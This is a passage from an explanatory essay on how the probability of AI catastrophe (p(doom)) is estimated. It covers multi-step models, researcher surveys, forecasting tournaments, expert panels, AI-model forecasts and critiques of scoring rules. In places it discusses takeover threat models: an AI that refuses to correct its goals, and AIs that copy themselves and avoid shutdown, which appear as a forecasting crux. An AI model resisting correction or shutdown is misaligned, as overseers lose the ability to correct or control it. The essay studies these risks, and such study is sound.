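- p₄ is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned won't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong.

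In this model a takeover leads to doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, in either of two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start. Or it may start out aligned and cause some harm nobody foresaw, such as a pollutant that turns out to be deadly, and refuse to change course. The total is:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four are 50%, the first route has a 12.5% chance and the second has 6.25%, so the total is about 19%. Carlsmith's six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. Assigning 50% to every step is therefore not a neutral way to express ignorance, since one model gives an estimate twelve times as high as the other.

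Growiec and Prettner know of no one who has asked experts for these four probabilities. They chose some values themselves to match totals that well-known people have given, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their examples give similar totals. The last column shows a further calculation with p₃ set to zero.

| Example | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total | Total if AI always starts out aligned |
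|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 12.5% |
| AI certain, people probably keep control | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| AI certain, takeover likely, AI probably benign | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% |

Someone who holds the second view should care a lot about keeping people in charge and being able to correct an AI later, because making sure the AI starts out aligned would remove only a quarter of the risk. On the third view, it would remove nearly half. So two people who both estimate the risk at "about 20%" might disagree about what to do first.

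The model also makes a big simplification by assuming there is no existential risk unless AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and misuse would add to the total. Their definition of "takeover" includes takeover by a benevolent AI, which they consider the best outcome. Christiano, by contrast, counted any AI takeover as irreversibly damaging humanity's future, so his 22% is not suitable as the p₂ in this formula.

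### Finding the disagreement

Splitting an estimate into steps is most useful when two people disagree. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, put his own probabilities into Carlsmith's six steps before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had probably set the fourth step too low, and that 4% was closer. He thought he and Carlsmith still differed because he was more optimistic about people's chances of fixing the problem, but that the difference was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

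The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees with Carlsmith much more. According to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he once put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called that too generous. If the probabilities of six steps multiply to such a small number, at least one of them must be below 8%, so it makes sense to ask which. One candidate, from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is the instrumental convergence thesis, which claims that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek power because power helps them achieve it. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

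In Carlsmith's model, this matters most at the third and fourth steps. A reader whom Thorstad persuades might cut the third from 40% to 10%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.3% if nothing else changed. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the same reader would lower p₃, because they give the thesis as one of six reasons why alignment is hard. The disagreement is then about whether a particular claim is true, which is easier to make progress on than a disagreement between 5% and one in five million. But Thorstad also doubts that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all, and choosing different steps won't resolve that doubt.

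Splitting an estimate into parts doesn't supply evidence for them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's steps and looks at what supports each. Unlike Carlsmith, it treats as a separate question whether an AI will know that it is an AI and know whether it is still in training. Multiplying the parts also hides how much thought went into each number. Carlsmith based his 65% for the first step on several investigations of AI progress, but said he hadn't thought very much about his 95% for the last step.

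Sometimes the final estimate depends surprisingly little on its parts. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* updates an estimate its author had made a year earlier by assigning probabilities to eleven claims, including reasons to doubt doom, such as that an unaligned superintelligence would spare us. The result was about 37.5%, which seemed far too high, so the author cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for things the model had missed. The new estimate is higher partly because some of the eleven probabilities changed. The original cut was by a factor of eleven, which is a bigger change than the difference between Carlsmith's result with ten points added to every step and his result with ten points subtracted.

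## Collecting estimates from experts, forecasters and AI models

An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps is still one person's judgement. Other researchers ask many people, or more recently many AI models, a single question. The typical answers range from about 0.1% to more than 20%, depending on whom they ask and how they define catastrophe.

### Surveys of AI researchers

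AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that in 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people and offered to pay them to take part. The team contacted everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues and whose contact details they could find. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those contacted took part, 2,778 researchers in total.

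The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The second version limited the question to the next 100 years. Its median was also 5%, and Grey and Segerie give its mean as 14.4%, which is probably the source of the "about 14%" in the Cosmos Institute essay. The third version counted only catastrophes caused by people failing to control AI, and its median was 10%.

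That last result would be inconsistent if it came from one person, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The 2022 round had the same inconsistency. But different people answered each version, and people who are guessing tend to pick round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a few respondents near the middle can move the median from one to the other. A difference between 5% and 10% in this survey therefore means little.

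The gap between the median and the mean matters more, because a journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16%. A minority of very high estimates pulls the mean to three times the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version ran from 0% to 70%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

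Critics have doubted whether the respondents are typical. A commenter on AI Impacts' post about the results objected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the invitation. In the FAQ, Grace argues that the invitation gave them no reason to expect questions about extinction, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people with a passion for AI safety didn't produce that figure. But 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, and they may differ even from the respondents who had thought little about the subject. Some of them would probably have raised the estimates, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who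 did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. It also points to links between the survey and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main concerns. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. She also notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

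The choice of respondents can matter far more than any of this. When researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Grace had run the 2024 round but not yet published the results when she wrote the FAQ. The commentator Richard Hanania may have reproduced them. He gives figures from an unnamed survey of December 2024, in which a quarter of researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. The source is most likely AI Impacts' 2024 round, since both the year and the outcome match. If so, whether the median rose from 5% to 10% in a year depends on which version of the question his figures come from, because one version already had a median of 10% in 2023.

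*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't reveal their probability estimates, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may want to slow down, while someone who puts it at 20% may think that slowing down is impossible.

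### Why researchers disagree with each other

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how researchers who worry about AI catastrophe differ from those who don't. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. He asked them how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

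About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Respondents who thought AI would remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself usually took catastrophic risks more seriously.

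Field also found that the people least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. Field suggests that advocates should start by explaining the basics.

His survey can't show that learning the ideas makes people worry, since it is equally plausible that people who already worry about AI read about it and that some of them then become safety researchers. Only about ten of his respondents worked on safety, and he recruited most of those through the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study. AI Impacts' results also give some reason to doubt that knowledge explains concern, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject had the same median as everyone else. The two findings can both be true if the difference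 is mostly between a few specialists and everyone else, since a few specialists hardly affect a median.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what people would say after months of argument, rather than the first reactions that a survey collects. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

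Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward the best forecast of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers instead paid bonuses for writing arguments that persuaded others and for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast, both of which they could measure immediately. The second bonus is meant to keep people honest, since a careless guess about a careful group's forecasts will usually be wrong. But it also rewards people for knowing the conventional opinion, which may be wrong.

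The table gives the median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI alone. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the figures for 2100.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
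| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' estimate of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, so they disagree partly about how soon the danger could come. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100 when asked to assume that somebody builds human-level AI by 2070, so the two groups also disagree about whether AI will become advanced enough to be dangerous. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI, since participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics.

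Few participants were persuaded to change their minds, even among the most active and with money on offer. Several later blamed the format. They argued in writing and at different times, so one often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Others' notes were hasty and hard to follow. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would tend to raise their estimates.

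The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the AI experts who gave the 3% estimate probably took AI risk more seriously than most AI researchers did. The forecasts are also old, as participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute also surveyed members of the public, and the results are a reason for caution about surveys. According to a commenter on the announcement, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave risks of extinction six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, a difference like that between 5% and one in 20 million. A percentage scale apparently makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect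 on experts, most of whom already had a view. This is plausible for the experts in the tournament, but less so for the AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the question before.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, have given higher estimates than the superforecasters did. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the site's mean forecast was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. A few very high forecasts may have raised this mean.

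### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. It chose 22 people who already disagreed strongly. The "concerned" group had eleven experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and by others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

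In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what changed their estimates. The organisers picked participants for their disagreement, so these medians don't show what any wider population believes. The project is more useful for narrowing down why the groups disagree. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

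Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought AI would take much longer to go far beyond humans at everything, that fewer AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and that killing everyone would remain hard even for a very advanced AI. They also had more faith that society would respond in time. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

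Most of the disagreement disappears when the two groups forecast a thousand years ahead. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will eventually cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being. This is a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier pair. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

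The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points. This is partly unavoidable, because if one observable event could settle the matter, the two groups would probably not have disagreed so much.

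This reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the observation that many large animals died out when humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the report suggested that this may not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to history.

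### Panels of experts

The tournament collected estimates at one point in time, whereas the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month for three years. This should eventually show whether the same experts become more or less worried. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

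The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row, which is not conditional on either scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

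| AI causes the death of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Forecasters on both sides explained that faster progress leaves governments and companies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt action before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

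The experts estimated the risk in a world where progress turns out to be slow. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder than people thought, which would also make it less dangerous. A world where governments hold back a technology that is ready to advance could be riskier or safer than that, so the table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, so the 2% for 2100 still includes futures where AI is a modest assistant in 2030 and extremely powerful by 2060.

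The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Superforecasters evidently expect serious AI accidents but doubt that these will grow into the largest disasters.

Asking experts to predict other people's judgments can lead to reporting errors. An early question for the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asked members to predict how other people would judge AI's progress, and the institute at first misreported the answers. It revised both the report and the post after a critic explained the error, according to readers' comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

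The other large panel considered a much milder kind of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI, including discrimination, cyberattacks and concentration of power. Many of them later became co-authors of the paper.

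For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

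The financial threshold of $100 billion is low. Carlsmith estimated that a trillion dollars was about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so one such hurricane would pass the threshold even if nobody died. The LEAP panel used the same sum to define only a "major harm event". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", and omitted the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not match each other. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

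The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers say that nobody should combine the figures into a total. The chance that something on the list happens is at least 21.5%, because it can't be lower than the chance of any one item. The figures are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them, as in the AI Impacts survey.

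The study was meant to rank risks, and it does that better than it measures them, but even the ranking is not clear-cut. When the researchers asked each expert for three main concerns, the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, according to the trade publication IDM.

### Asking AI models

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Each answer had to include a probability, a 90% confidence range, a short explanation, and the most likely cause from a list of four.

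The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 were five times as spread out. Loss of control over AI ranked as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents inside organisations and deliberate misuse.

The close agreement among the models' 241 estimates is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately. The usual formula puts the uncertainty in the average at only about 0.3 percentage points (a standard deviation of 4.6 points divided by the square root of 241), but it assumes that the errors are independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including the published surveys, and developers then trained them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. If the text is wrong,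 the models will all be wrong together, and adding another hundred wouldn't help. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks it unlikely that the models were judging independently.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain if the models only repeat published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate but raised the top of its range by up to 2.7 percentage points. The more capable models may draw on better information about what AI can do, or they may only be better at reproducing what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. He used only one English prompt,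 and he averaged five answers because his results show that a single answer from a model is fairly noisy.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead uses AI models as forecasters. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026, has four of the most capable models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with reasons. The system runs weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), and the published forecast is the median of the four.

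At launch, AIRO put the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts' answers to a similar question were 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The forecasts can also change quickly. A few weeks after the launch, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5%.

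The institute trusts the models because the best of them have caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions, but that skill may not carry over to events that have never happened. For example, AIRO estimated at launch that the risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI improved faster than expected. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions of this kind among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

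AIRO's models have access to the surveys and the LEAP reports, so their forecasts are no more independent of human opinion than the answers Kauk collected. AIRO has the advantage of also forecasting smaller losses of life and money. Harford points out that people can observe these losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

### Which results can be compared

Rows with the same letter have the same outcome and deadline, or nearly so. Rows with different letters answer different questions.

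| Set | Outcome | Deadline | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| A | Same | None | 241 AI models, 2026 | 10% |
| B | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| B | Same | 2100 | Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| C | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 11 concerned participants, 2023 | 20% |
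| C | Same | 2100 | 11 sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% |
| D | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| D | Same | 2100 | Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| D | Same | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% |
| D | Same | 2100 | AIRO's four AI models, 2026 | 12.3% |
| E | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of loss, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 272 Delphi experts, no new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |

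The highest estimate in the table, the Delphi panel's 21.5%, is for the mildest event. That event also has the nearest deadline, so it may still be the most urgent.

Rows in the same set also need careful comparison. In Set D, the experts' estimate falls from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, although AI improved enormously in that time. This may not mean that experts became less worried, because the two figures come from different people, and the tournament's experts had unusually close ties to a movement that worries about AI. Measuring a shift in opinion requires asking the same people the same question twice, which LEAP could do if it repeats the question before the panel ends.

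## Judging how far an estimate can be trusted

After arguing about AI for eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics still put the risk at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%. When two weather forecasters disagree that much, people can check which has been right more often. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can do this for extinction, and that governments should therefore disregard the estimates. They made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when estimates like Hubinger's were in the news.

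### Counting, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by a tolerable 20%. The choice matters more in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, and a forecaster could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have counted animal extinctions, past economic transformations and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

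A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. Impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so scientists can estimate how often ones larger than any they have seen will happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computation a human brain does and assume that human-level AI will need about as much. Both the guess and the assumption are shaky, and neither has any bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

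The estimates therefore rest on judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

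Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's good record helps in judging estimates of AI catastrophe, though people do sometimes rely on a record when they can't check a judgement themselves. If someone who had called every election correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it, because predicting elections well doesn't show much skill at predicting alien landings. Forecasts for 2100 take too long to check, and nobody could ever check a forecast of extinction that came true. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that no record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

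Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a legislator who sees "10%" will assume that a tested method produced it, as one does for almost every other forecast legislators see. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They favour forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. He and Kapoor are right that nobody has a tested method for AI catastrophe. Their claim about rare risks is weaker, and it is mathematical, so anyone can check it.

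### Can a record expose exaggeration?

Forecasters measure skill with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Scores closer to zero are better, and the same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

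Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports them exactly. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million events for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

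The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then only slightly. If *e* is the lowest probability G will give (here 0.01), F's average advantage per event is roughly *e*² under the logarithmic score and *e*³ under the Brier score. Luck affects both forecasters' scores far more than that. The number of events needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so it is roughly 1/*e*⁴, or 10⁸, under the logarithmic score and 1/*e*⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier score.

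But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events, so most of the luck comes from whose events happened to be easier to predict. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on any event whose true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those events cancels out.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but it isn't difficult. For an event whose true probability *p* is below *e*, F's expected lead under the logarithmic score is very nearly:

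*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the two agree, the lead is *e*²/4, or 0.000025 per event. The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck affects it, is also about *e*²/4 per event. After N events, F's expected lead is therefore N*e*²/4, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so:

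N = 1.645² × 4/*e*² ≈ 108,000

Only one event in a hundred helps distinguish F from G. A tournament limited to events with a probability below 1% would need about 1,100 of them. The same method gives similar answers for the Brier score.

| Scoring rule | Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same events | Same events, all less than 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 110,000 | about 1,100 |
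| Brier | about a trillion | about 81,000 | about 810 |

The last column is rough, because only four to six of those events would happen, but it is clearly far below a hundred million. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the first forecaster were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened (0.99 to the power 300).

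A track record can expose someone who exaggerates rare risks, though it would take more questions than the 172 in the 2022 tournament. The events would also have to be independent. A thousand questions about AI disasters wouldn't count as a thousand tests, because a single fact, such as how hard AI is to control, might decide most of them. Questions about coups, dam failures and epidemics would be better. They could show that a forecaster generally inflates small risks, which would be a good reason to discount her p(doom). Even if she passed the test, she could still be wrong about AI, because an AI catastrophe may be unlike any of those events.

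### Probabilities for things that happen once

Some critics go further and say that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander replies that everyone accepts an engineer's claim that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto by then is even less likely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is less likely still. A percentage expresses the same kind of judgement more precisely.

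Alexander also argues that a probability is not meant to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. A listener who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask the speaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that such probabilities are fine in principle. The disagreement is about how much weight other people should give the number, and his best example is less helpful on that question. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, are so well calibrated that an oil trader would do better using their probability of an impeachment than any other number, but that is because they have a record on questions of that kind. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the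 clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal a contradiction. Suppose Tom puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will black out a whole country by 2030, and says such a blackout would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These three beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times his total. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if he had said "almost certainly not", "unlikely" and "I'd be more worried".

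Changes in an estimate can be informative even when its level is doubtful. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it had reached 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th. If the same forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe doubled in a year, it would be worth asking why, even if the original figure was doubtful.

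### Doubt about low estimates

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but nobody can check that probability either. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

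The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, as writing that predictions of AI catastrophe "are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters, whose estimates are very low, are probably closer to the truth. These views are compatible, but the second needs its own justification. Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates. The same article mentions a group of nine expert forecasters who in 2023 estimated a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200.

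Very low estimates are especially sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice that anyone assessing a risk should allow for errors in the assessment. Thorstad's estimate is one in five million. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was badly wrong, and a 10% risk of doom in that case, those two numbers alone would give 0.1%, five thousand times his estimate. The same correction lowers very high estimates, but by a much smaller factor. Someone at 95% who allows a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and a 5% risk in that case, ends up at 77%.

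Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden is on people who want restrictions to justify their high estimates. This principle is about who has to persuade whom, and it could be right even if the risk isn't low.

### Who gives the estimates, and what they copy

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high partly because of who gives them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would make it obvious if forecasters were biased towards incumbents, but there are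 no comparable outcomes to reveal a bias in forecasts of extinction.

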